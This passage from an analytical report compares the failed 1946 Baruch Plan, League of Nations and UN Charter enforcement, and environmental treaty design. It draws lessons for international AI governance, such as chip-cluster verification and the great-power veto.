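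Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning there were more than enough causes to produce it. That seems right, but the causes were not equally important. The veto clause probably mattered least, because a Soviet government with no other objections could have accepted the rest of the plan and bargained over that clause. Inspection and the order of steps mattered more, mainly because each government expected the other to end up with the bomb. The talks are good evidence that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was ready to entrust its security to an international body, even though the United States had proposed one.

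### Whether a weaker plan would have passed

The original Acheson–Lilienthal plan was weaker than Baruch's because it had no penalties and left the veto in place. It would probably also have failed, since it still required international ownership and unusual access to Soviet territory. Gromyko's proposal was weaker still, and the United States could not accept it because Washington would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building one.

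Later attempts at compromise met the same disagreement. Holloway's documents show that in November 1948 Soviet officials drafted instructions on a proposal to give countries quotas for atomic production. They considered quotas useless unless states prohibited atomic weapons, but the British and Americans disagreed.

In the same month that they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a resolution that required much less of them. On 14 December 1946, about two weeks before the split vote in the Atomic Energy Commission, the General Assembly's main political committee unanimously approved a resolution on reducing armaments. It started as an American draft, and Molotov obtained most of the changes he wanted. The resolution urged the Security Council to move faster towards keeping atomic weapons out of national armed forces, but it didn't require any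 government to open a plant to inspectors or give up a bomb.

A compromise might have covered regular inspections of declared civilian plants, which is close to what the International Atomic Energy Agency began to do after its founding in 1957. This would have had some value as a start in 1946. But the American bomb programme and the secret Soviet one could both have continued under it, so it would not have prevented the arms race that the Commission was trying to avoid, and probably no other weaker plan would have either.

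### How much of this carries over to AI

The consultants' "red light" is the most useful idea to carry over to AI. The MIRI draft uses a version of it, under which any large undeclared cluster of AI chips would be a violation, whatever its owner was training. Checking for undeclared clusters is much easier than judging intentions, but restricting chips would cost far more than restricting uranium would have in 1946, when uranium had little commercial use. Governments also ran the early atomic programmes, whereas private companies build most AI and sell it worldwide.

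The order of steps might be easier to agree on for AI than it was for the bomb. No country has a monopoly on AI like the one the United States had on the bomb, so two leading powers could stop development at the same time, without either having to disarm first. A government that was slightly behind might still refuse, because a freeze would lock in its rival's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. A country that is behind in AI may therefore have a stronger reason to cheat than the Soviet Union did, but also more to gain from an agreement that really stops the leader.

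Other differences make agreement on AI look less likely. In 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and the great powers had just fought a terrible war as allies, but they still failed to agree. AI has caused no disaster on that scale, and experts still disagree about whether it could. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than in the 1940s, and that they knew more about each other.

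The case also shows how quickly a radical idea can become official policy. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the American government formally offered to give up its most powerful weapon to an international authority. Chesterman's 2025 remark that there was no appetite for a strong AI agency could become outdated just as fast after a serious accident. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such support can be shallow. People back international control for different reasons, some of which may be cynical. An AI company or a government might likewise propose a strict treaty partly because it expected a rival to refuse.

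They are also careful about how much one case can prove, since a single large shock might have changed the outcome. A more basic limit is that the Authority never existed, so its failure to win Soviet support is not evidence of how well it would have controlled uranium, caught violators or resisted capture by its strongest members.

American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues reported a general view that the country's lead would shrink greatly over the next five to twenty years. The first Soviet atomic test came less than three and a half years later and surprised most American intelligence and military planners. A government that overestimates its lead will ask for too much in return for giving it up, and may have little left to offer when it learns its mistake.

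## Whether a great power can be compelled: the League of Nations and the UN Charter

Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, the League of Nations and the United Nations both faced great powers that broke their rules. Their founders relied on collective security, a promise by all members to act together against any aggressor. The League began work in 1920, and by 1936 two of its strongest members had attacked other members and kept the territory they seized.

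### What League members promised

Under Article 10 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, members promised to protect each other's territory and independence against outside attack. If an attack came, the League's Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats, would only advise on how to keep that promise.

Article 16 was much stricter. Members had agreed to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the Council, and to wait three months after the result before going to war. If a member went to war in breach of these rules, this automatically counted as an act of war against all the others, who had to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The Council would then recommend what forces each member should contribute.

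The Covenant required no vote to punish a violation, but somebody still had to decide that one had happened. Article 5 required every member at the meeting to agree to most decisions, and by 1936 the Council had fifteen members. The Office of the Historian's annotated text, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, sets out the exceptions. A majority could appoint investigators, and under Article 15 the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count.

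In October 1921 the Assembly, where every member had a vote, weakened Article 16, the Covenant's sanctions clause, with nineteen resolutions on how to apply it. *Economic Sanctions*, a 1935 newspaper article in Papers Past, reprints their text. The fourth resolution made it each member's duty "to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. The Council could give an opinion, recommend a starting date and invite members to act. A government that found a breach was still legally bound to impose sanctions, but one that wanted to avoid them could decide that no breach had occurred. The resolutions were to apply only until amendments to the Covenant came into force. The amendments to Article 16 never did, so the resolutions still applied in 1935.

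### Manchuria

On 18 September 1931, Japanese troops stationed along a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, began to seize the region. China appealed to the League Council under Article 11, which covered any threat of war and did not bar the parties from voting. The Council's draft resolution, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Resolution Voted Upon by the Council of the League of Nations* (1931), called on Japan to withdraw its troops to the railway zone before 16 November. On 24 October, thirteen members voted for the draft, but Japan's vote against it was enough to defeat it.

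Two days after the vote, Ireland's delegate, Seán Lester, wrote that Japan had suffered a heavy moral defeat and that the League had already achieved a substantial success by preventing war and making a first-class power answer to the Council (*Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe*, 1931). Japan went on to occupy all of Manchuria and set up a puppet state there, Manchukuo.

China then turned to Article 15, under which Japan could not block a decision. A League commission investigated, and on 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report that found against Japan. Time's *The League Crushing Verdict* gives the vote as 42 to 1, with Siam abstaining and thirteen other members absent or not voting. The Assembly recommended that Japan withdraw and that members refuse to recognise Manchukuo. By then, seventeen months after the first attack, Japanese troops were starting a new offensive.

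Members did little to follow up the verdict. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that Japan's action did not resemble an invasion of another country. He stopped new licences for arms exports to both China and Japan, but let British companies fill their existing orders. Chinese diplomats had already protested that an embargo on both sides would help Japan, which was far better armed. In a League committee, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia said it was too early even to discuss an arms embargo. Neither China nor Japan had declared war, which gave reluctant governments a legal excuse not to apply Article 16.

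Japan gave notice in March 1933 that it would leave the League. It kept Manchuria until 1945.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia had belonged to the League since 1923. Italy spent months shipping troops to its colonies bordering Ethiopia, then invaded the country on 3 October 1935. Four days later, every Council member except the two parties found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant.

Fifty of the 54 members represented in the Assembly accepted this finding. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* lists Austria, Hungary and Albania as voting against it with Italy, while TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* reports one vote against and three abstentions.

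This time Italy could not use the unanimity rule to veto sanctions, because each state was acting for itself. The Assembly only expressed a wish that members set up a committee to coordinate the measures each was considering. According to *Entschließungen und Vorschläge über die Anwendung von Maßnahmen* (1936), a German law journal's collection of the documents, this wording reflected each state's legal independence under Article 16. By the end of October, 50 states had accepted an arms embargo, 47 a ban on credit and 46 a ban on Italian imports, according to Papers Past's *Nations and Sanctions*.

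The economic sanctions took effect on 18 November. They barred members from lending to Italy, buying its goods or selling it arms and certain other war materials. The export ban did not cover oil, coal, pig iron or steel, on the grounds that Italy could get them from countries outside the League. Britain and France also left open the Suez Canal, through which Italy supplied its army. Mulder (2022), in *The economic weapon*, writes that a serious threat would have included closing it.

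Britain and France were trying to punish Italy without fighting it. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, finds that the British cabinet thought it would lose the coming election badly if it imposed no sanctions, but wanted above all to avoid a war. France wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Italy, which both Britain and France regarded as a partner against Nazi Germany. In December 1935 newspapers revealed that the British and French foreign ministers had drafted a plan to give Italy a large part of Ethiopia.

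### What the sanctions cost Italy

The sanctions did hurt Italian trade. Britain exported 420,373 tons of coal to Italy in December 1934 but only 19,098 tons a year later, according to the Evening Post's *Effect of Sanctions* (1936). The League had not banned coal exports, so the fall probably had more to do with Italy's difficulty in paying. The Italian government asked women to donate their jewellery, which it melted down for gold. Italy's total coal imports fell by about 36 per cent from 1935 to 1936, but its crude oil imports rose by 37 per cent, according to figures in Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*.

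The sanctions did not stop the Italian army in time. Strang estimates that the boycott of Italian goods needed roughly a year to use up Italy's foreign currency. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the sanctions began. Citing Mulder, Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023) reports that British officials also later concluded that Italy had won before its reserves ran out.

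An oil embargo might have worked faster. In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that an embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective, and only if the United States held its exports to their pre-1935 level. If the League had imposed one with its other sanctions in November, it could have been fully effective by early March, while large Ethiopian armies were still fighting, but starting when the experts reported would have been too late.

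Historians disagree about whether it would have stopped the war. Ristuccia's working paper concluded that the League would have failed if it had tried an embargo on crude oil alone. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), also considers fuel oil and oil residues, and concludes that an embargo could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports at peacetime levels. That was a modest condition, but American companies were doing the opposite. Strang reports that their oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. President Roosevelt had no legal power to stop them, and the Senate refused to give it to him, according to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*

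The League voted to end its sanctions against Italy on 4 July 1936. Ethiopia's armies had collapsed, and Hitler's troops had marched into the Rhineland in March, which made Britain and France keener to have Italy on their side. Italy instead moved closer to Germany and gave notice in 1937 that it would leave the League.

Mulder thinks the League's real failure was not helping Ethiopia defend itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued at the time that large loans would transform Ethiopia's defence. Lending would also have avoided having to wear Italy down slowly, although by autumn 1935 there was little time to turn money into weapons and trained troops.

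### The powers outside the League

The League never included all the great powers. The US Senate refused to ratify the peace treaty that contained the Covenant. In 1921 the United States signed a separate peace treaty with Germany, which provided that no League action would bind the United States without its consent. The Soviet Union joined only in September 1934, after Japan and Germany had announced that they were leaving. The League expelled it in December 1939, after it attacked Finland.

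Members could easily leave the League. They had to give two years' notice and fulfil their obligations in the meantime, but Germany stopped taking part as soon as it gave notice. The League's strongest verdict against a great power before the Ethiopian crisis was on Japan's seizure of Manchuria, and its most visible result was that Japan left.

### How the UN Charter answered

In 1945 the founders of the United Nations kept the League's idea of collective security but redesigned nearly everything else. They gave responsibility for peace to a Security Council with five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The Council had eleven members in all at first and has had fifteen since the 1960s.

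| | League Covenant | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides that a state has broken the peace** | Each member, after 1921 | The Security Council (Article 39) |
| **Economic sanctions** | Automatic on paper, but left to each member in practice | The Council can order them (Article 41), and every member must obey (Article 25) |
| **Armed force** | The Council recommends what members should contribute | The Council can take military action (Article 42), with forces that members agree to keep on call (Article 43) |
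| **Who can block action** | Any Council member, except where the parties' votes don't count | Any permanent member (Article 27) |

Under Article 40 the Council can also order temporary measures, such as a ceasefire, while it considers what to do. People had blamed the League's failure on a lack of legal powers, and the Security Council has those powers. A government can no longer avoid imposing sanctions by deciding that there has been no aggression, and small states can no longer block action.

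A permanent member of the Security Council can veto almost any decision that is not procedural. If it is a party to a dispute, it must abstain from votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, although the Council has applied this rule inconsistently. It need not abstain from votes on sanctions or force, even if it is the aggressor.

### The bargain over the veto

The great powers disagreed at first about how far the veto should go. At Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944, the Soviet Union wanted the power to block even the discussion of a dispute. Britain thought no state should be able to veto a resolution on a dispute it was party to. At Yalta, in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the compromise in Article 27. Soviet delegates later tried again to extend the veto to discussion, but Stalin gave way when an envoy from President Truman raised the issue with him.

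Smaller states tried to narrow the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring. They sent the great powers 22 questions about what it covered. Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes while keeping it for sanctions and force, so that a single power could not stop the Council from investigating a dispute or suggesting terms.

The great powers replied that an investigation can start a chain of events that ends in enforcement, so they needed a veto from the first step. They also pointed out that they couldn't act alone, because a decision needed seven of the eleven votes and five of the six elected members could block it by voting together.

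The great powers defended the veto mainly by threatening that there would be no Charter without it. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the Charter during a speech and told the delegates that they would be doing the same if they defeated the veto. The conference rejected the Australian amendment by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions.

Nobody tested whether the great powers would have walked away. Truman later wrote that the US Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto. That is plausible for a veto over sending Americans to war, but Australia's proposal would have kept that veto. The San Francisco conference is good evidence that the great powers insisted on a veto over enforcement, but weaker evidence that they would have walked away without a veto over investigations.

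### What the Security Council did with its powers

The forces on call were never created. In 1946 and 1947, the military staffs of the five permanent members tried to agree on what each should provide. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equally, while the others wanted contributions that differed in kind but were comparable overall. No UN member has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement, so the Council has had to ask states to volunteer forces whenever it wanted to use force.

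It first did so in June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council because the defeated Nationalist government still held China's seat, so he could not veto the response. The Council recommended that members help South Korea and asked the United States to name a commander. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, though most of the foreign soldiers were American. They drove the North Koreans back, but Communist China then entered the war with a huge army, and the fighting ended in 1953 near the old border.

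The Soviet delegate returned in August 1950 and resumed using the veto. In November the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which lets it hold an emergency session when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. The Assembly can recommend sanctions or force but cannot order them.

The Assembly used this procedure during the Suez crisis of 1956, the clearest case of great powers backing down. Israel attacked Egypt under a plan made with Britain and France, which then vetoed calls for a ceasefire and sent their own troops. The Assembly called for a ceasefire by a large majority, which made the isolation of Britain and France obvious. Britain stopped within days, but mainly because the pound was in trouble and Britain needed help from its ally, the United States, which refused to support the currency until the fighting ended.

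Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, as the Cold War was ending. The Security Council demanded a withdrawal the same day and ordered almost complete economic sanctions four days later, including a ban on buying Iraqi oil. The League had needed more than six weeks to impose much weaker sanctions on Italy. Iraq still didn't withdraw, and in November the Council voted twelve to two, with China abstaining, to authorise Kuwait's allies to use "all necessary means" after 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February.

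On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution telling Russia to withdraw. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The veto doesn't apply to calling an emergency session of the General Assembly, so the Council called one. There, 141 states voted to demand a withdrawal and five voted against, but Russia continued the war. In April the Assembly decided to hold a debate every time a permanent member casts a veto, which makes a veto slightly more embarrassing but doesn't override it.

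States that wanted to punish Russia did it themselves, much as League members had punished Italy. The first sanctions spared Russian oil and gas because Western governments feared how voters would react to high energy prices. Mulder, writing in the first days of the war, noticed that this repeated one of the omissions from the sanctions on Italy.

### Missing powers or unwilling members

Some people attribute the League's failure to its lack of powers, since it had no army, needed unanimity and could not order anyone to act. Others say its members had enough power between them but would not use it.

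| Aggressor | What the institution could do | Great powers that fought the aggressor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1931–33 | Condemn, and invite each member to impose sanctions | None | Japan kept Manchuria |
| Italy, 1935–36 | The same | None | Italy conquered Ethiopia |
| North Korea, 1950 | Recommend military help | United States, Britain, France | Invasion repelled, then stalemate with China |
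| Iraq, 1990–91 | Order sanctions and authorise force | United States, Britain, France | Iraq driven out |
| Russia, 2022 | Almost nothing, because of the veto | None | Russia fought on |

The second explanation fits these cases better. In 1950 the UN had no forces of its own and could only make a recommendation, but it got an army because the United States wanted to fight. The unanimity rule did stop the Council in October 1931, but it did not prevent the 1933 verdict or the 1935 sanctions. No rule prevented Britain and France from closing the canal to an aggressor. The same Covenant worked against weaker states. According to Mulder, the League turned back a Yugoslav incursion into Albania in 1921 and ended a Greek border war with Bulgaria in 1925 just by threatening sanctions.

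Cowardice alone does not explain their unwillingness. Suppose an act of aggression would make each of ten states lose 2 units of welfare. If stopping a weak aggressor takes 10 units in total, each state gives up 1 to avoid losing 2. If stopping a great power takes 50, each gives up 5 to avoid losing 2, and most governments would prefer to let the aggression go. Stopping the great power would be justified only if it made a later disaster less likely. If each state would lose 100 in a world war, they should act if doing so reduces the chance of one by more than three percentage points. In 1935 such a reduction was quite possible, but no cabinet could prove it, whereas the risk to the British fleet in the Mediterranean was easy to see.

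Blaming "unwilling members" can also explain almost any failure after the event, and it leaves out others who mattered, such as the American oil companies, which were outside the League. Enforcement powers can also affect how willing members are. A government that doubts its neighbours will join in has good reason to hold back, and a binding order or a force already on call would remove some of that doubt. The Council's quick order against Iraq probably helped in this way. But governments have to give an institution those powers before the crisis, and the failure of Article 43 suggests that great powers are no more willing to commit their forces in advance than to use them when the time comes.

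### Whether the veto bought participation

Defenders of the veto say it kept the great powers in the UN. The Soviet Union was repeatedly outvoted in the early Security Council but stayed a member, whereas Japan had left the League after losing one vote. No permanent member has left the UN. By 2026 the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 164 vetoes, the United States 95, Britain 32, China 23 and France 18. About a quarter of these vetoes only blocked new members from joining. The total understates the veto's effect, because diplomats often drop a draft resolution when they know a permanent member will block it.

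But in 1919 the Senate refused to join the League even though the United States would have had a permanent seat on its Council and, under the unanimity rule, could have blocked most decisions there. The Senate's main worry was Article 10, which seemed to commit Americans to defend foreign borders whether or not Congress agreed. The UN Charter contains no such automatic duty. A permanent member has to fight or impose sanctions only after a Security Council decision, which it can block. The great powers seem to have needed protection from having to punish others as well as from being punished themselves.

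The veto also only partly explains the UN's membership. A permanent seat brings prestige, and after 1945 nuclear weapons gave the great powers a reason to keep talking. States without a veto have stayed as well. Still, the participation argument is stronger for the UN than for most institutions, because the great powers said plainly that they wanted a veto, got it, and have remained for more than eighty years.

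The veto meant that collective security no longer covered the states best able to break the peace. Permanent members have also used it to protect their friends. The United States has cast 51 of its vetoes to protect Israel, and Russia 18 to protect Syria. Supporters of the veto answer that the UN would break apart if it tried to use force against a great power, and that the attempt could start the war it was meant to prevent. This is a serious argument, especially since 1949, when a second power got nuclear weapons. But supporters who make it are arguing for leaving great powers alone, and they concede that the UN cannot compel them.

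### A technology led by permanent members

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members of the Security Council. If the Council decided that some use of AI threatened international peace, it could in principle order every state to license large training runs or stop selling chips to a violator. In 2004 it similarly required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. Such orders could be useful against a small country or a criminal group, but they could not bind the United States or China against its will, because each can veto them.

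An agreement between those two wouldn't be enough either, because Russia, Britain and France could each block it. Allies could also be exempt in practice, because the United States or China could veto action against a friendly country where its companies had built data centres. These vetoes are one reason to give an AI agreement its own council, as the MIRI draft does, but the draft recreates the veto for the two states that matter most.

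Chesterman finds a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" in AI governance. The actors able to govern AI have too little reason to do so, and those who want it governed lack the power. The veto would give some of the actors who have that power a legal right to block action.

Exempting the leading states would do fairly little harm if the main worry is terrorists or careless companies in small states, but a lot if the worry is that the leading states themselves will race to build something they can't control. Nuclear powers are also beyond UN punishment, but each has feared retaliation if it used its weapons. That fear doesn't prevent an accident in a laboratory whose owners believe their system is safe.

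Outsiders would still have some ways to pressure a leading power. Britain gave way in 1956 because it needed American money, and Italy might have given way in 1936 if it had lost American oil. Taiwan and the Netherlands have some leverage over both leading AI powers through their chip suppliers, but they depend heavily on American protection, so they are unlikely to use that leverage against Washington. No ally has as much power over the United States as the United States had over Britain in 1956.

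It may be more realistic to keep the veto over penalties and drop it for investigations. In 1946, Baruch instead fought to remove the veto over punishment. The League's great powers had accepted a rule that let a majority appoint investigators, although the UN's great powers refused one. A critical report would probably change a leading power's conduct no more than the 1933 report changed Japan's. But the other leading power could learn from it whether its rival was still keeping the bargain and, unlike the League's members in 1933, might have both the means and a strong reason to respond.

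## Whether stronger commitments reduce membership

The UN kept the great powers as members by letting them block any penalty. Environmental treaties offer a broader test of whether strict rules reduce membership, because there are hundreds of them and their requirements range from demanding to minimal.

### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

No third party can enforce an environmental agreement between states, so an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving. Barrett (1994) built two models of this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and in both of them agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The example below is a simplified version of the first model.

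Twenty states share a polluted sea. Cleaning up costs a state 10, and each state that cleans up gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state acting alone would pay 10 to get 3, so without an agreement no state acts. If all twenty act, each pays 10 and gets 60.

Now suppose some of them sign a treaty and decide together whether to comply. Each member's clean-up costs the group 10 and brings 3 to every member, so it benefits the group only if there are at least four members.

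| Members | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (not worth complying) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 200 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 250 |
| 20 | 50 | – | 1,000 |

A group of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop complying and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to 0. In a group of five, a member does better by leaving, because the other four keep complying and its own gain rises from 5 to 12. Larger groups lose members in the same way until four are left, and the treaty then achieves a fifth of the possible gain.

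More states stay in a treaty when less is at stake. If each clean-up gave every state only 0.6, the stable group would have seventeen members, but they would produce a total gain of only 34 out of a possible 40. A treaty may therefore have many members because there was little to gain from it.

Other models give more hopeful results. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* lets members cooperate less than fully and finds that a small group can grow over time. In this model, broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep, longer-lasting ones. That favours starting with modest commitments if the problem can wait.

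### A penalty for staying out

A state that joins pays 10 and gets back 3 from its own clean-up, so joining leaves it 7 worse off. If members impose a penalty of more than 7 on outsiders, every state is better off joining, however many have already joined. A deeper treaty needs a larger penalty. If members had to clean up twice as much, at twice the cost and benefit, the penalty would have to be more than 14.

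Most penalties also depend on the size of the group. Suppose each member's refusal to trade with an outsider hurts it by 0.5. Fourteen members can impose a penalty of exactly 7, which isn't quite enough, but once there are fifteen, all the others want to join. Many treaties therefore take effect only after a minimum number of ratifications, so that the first members don't have to meet the commitments alone.

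Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. If cutting off trade with a holdout costs each member 1, and the holdout's clean-up is worth 3 to each, every member gains 2 overall if the holdout gives in, but only adds to its losses if the holdout never does. A large country may well expect the members to give up first. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to change behaviour may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

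### When one non-member can cause the whole harm

In the sea example, every clean-up helps a little, whatever the others do. Suppose instead that the benefit of 60 comes only if all twenty states comply. Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* calls this a "weakest link" problem. One of its examples is smallpox. As long as the virus was spreading in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating.

This removes the temptation to let others do the work. If the other nineteen comply, a state gets 50 by complying and nothing by holding out, so all twenty may comply even without penalties. But if even one of the others holds out, a state that complies loses 10, so it is also stable for nobody to comply.

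To risk the 10, a state has to believe that the chance of all the others complying is more than one in six. That is easy with one partner, but with 19, if it judges each separately, it must think each at least 91 per cent likely to comply, and with 189, about 99 per cent. Few governments are that sure of so many others, especially when some are fighting civil wars or can't control their own territory. Inspection helps even if nobody can punish a violation, because it gives willing states the assurance they need. Before the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, international commissions checked that countries where it had spread were free of it.

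If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a ban on it would be a weakest-link problem, but harder than eradicating smallpox, because no country wanted smallpox. In the example, a state that expects to gain more than 50 from breaking the rule will break it, and the other nineteen will have complied for nothing. Inspectors who can count a country's chips still can't find out how much its leaders expect to gain from a decisive lead.

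### Which treaties attract members

Bernauer and colleagues tested whether deeper commitments reduced participation in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded which features each text contained and counted its ratifications up to 2006, adjusting for how long it had been open for ratification.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
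| Monitoring | 6% more (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | 6% more (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid for any member | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |

Specific targets seem to discourage states from joining, but monitoring and enforcement provisions don't. Bernauer and colleagues admit that many of the enforcement provisions may be nominal, in which case states had no reason to fear them. For example, they describe the Kyoto Protocol as having enforcement because a committee reviews progress, though that committee can't punish anyone. The sample also leaves out treaties that negotiators failed to conclude, some of which may have failed because somebody insisted on real penalties.

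The figure for aid is so large that aid can hardly be the only cause. Negotiators who want every country to join are likely to offer aid, while those writing a treaty on a narrow subject may not. Barrett argues that payments alone do almost nothing to deepen an agreement that has to enforce itself. In his account of the Montreal Protocol, payments mostly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

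The study also can't measure the effect of Montreal's restrictions on trade with non-members, which may be the most important thing about the treaty. Bernauer and colleagues give Montreal and Kyoto the same values for every feature in their model. The model predicts 145 ratifications for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto only because Montreal had been open ten years longer.

### When members can promise different amounts

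Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Under that assumption, admitting a reluctant state lowers the common standard. If members can have different limits, a reluctant state can join with a weak commitment while the others keep strong ones.

In one of his examples, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to about 3.5. A treaty among all five cuts it to about 2.2, although the fifth state reduces its emissions by only a third. Three of the others reduce theirs by 89 per cent instead of 67, because they get something in return from the fifth.

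Gilligan's result depends on a rule that the talks start again unless every invited state accepts. In the example, the fifth state would be better off if the other four went ahead without it, but the rule doesn't allow that. He calls this a limitation of the model. It is also the main difference from Barrett's model, in which outsiders can benefit without contributing, so the two results don't contradict each other.

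In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that states face a trade-off between the number of members and the depth of commitments when they make their first trade agreement as a group, but not in later agreements. They attribute the trade-off to the members of a larger group wanting more varied things.

Letting reluctant states do less works well for pollution, where every reduction helps, but badly for a weakest-link problem. If one very capable AI model could cause a catastrophe, an agreement can't let one country train it in exchange for extra restraint by the others. A common ceiling on training computation, as in the MIRI draft, is the kind of identical rule that makes it hard for an agreement to have both many members and strong commitments.

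### Whether treaties had their intended effects

Joining a treaty doesn't mean that it works. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected the existing statistical studies of what treaties achieved. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as one of the researchers, Mathieu Poirier, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

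Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no significant effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Among these treaties, enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

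This is some of the best statistical evidence for penalties, but it doesn't prove that they caused the better results, because governments that accept penalties may have been more committed from the start. Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman say the research needs to improve in quality and range. To compare very different studies, the team converted their results into Z-statistics, which depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect.

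Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement provisions. That makes sense if their members can punish each other anyway by closing their markets.

Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have smaller effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators weaken a text when they need more governments to agree, which supports the idea of a trade-off between strong commitments and wide membership. They also found larger effects right after signing than after a treaty took legal force, and think that the negotiations themselves may change what governments do. That explanation fits the managerial school's view. But governments may also sign when they are already about to change course, as Downs and colleagues would suspect.

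The two large studies cover different sets of treaties, and a provision that counts as enforcement in the first might not count in the second. Combining them therefore does not show that negotiators can add penalties without losing members.

### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main promise** | Cut, and later end, the use of ozone-destroying chemicals | Binding emission limits for industrialised countries | Targets that each country sets for itself |
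| **Penalty for staying out** | Members restrict trade in the chemicals | None | None |
| **Membership** | Every UN member | Most countries, but not the United States | Nearly every country, but the United States has left twice |
| **Result** | About 98 per cent of the chemicals phased out | Small cuts by some members, while global emissions rose | Lower projected warming, but emissions still rising in 2024 |

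The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with only 29 member states and the European Community, but they used 82 per cent of the world's CFCs, according to Gilligan. Members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Developing countries got extra time and, from 1990, help from a fund paid for by rich countries. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

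The trade restrictions probably helped, but much of the success may have been due to the low cost of complying. Chemical companies such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. US government estimates from the time implied that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States by more than it cost, even if no other country made cuts. In terms of the sea example, a country's own clean-up was worth more to it than the 10 it cost, so the large producers didn't need the threat of a penalty to act.

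The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average by 2008–12. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared that polluting industries would move to countries without limits. China and India joined because Kyoto didn't require them to cut their emissions. Russia's limit was equal to its 1990 emissions, but its industry had collapsed and its emissions were almost 29 per cent below that level by 2005, so it had spare permits.

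When the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded more generous credit for their forests as a condition for joining. Granting it brought both countries into the treaty but weakened its commitments. Even so, Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target. A rule adopted later required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, but Canada withdrew before the rule could affect it. Barrett's 2008 criticism of compliance with Kyoto was a little too harsh, because the countries that stayed met their limits, some by buying permits or credits.

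Promises without penalties had already failed before Kyoto. In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed reducing global carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make such a cut, but none did. Global emissions had risen by 32 per cent by 2004.

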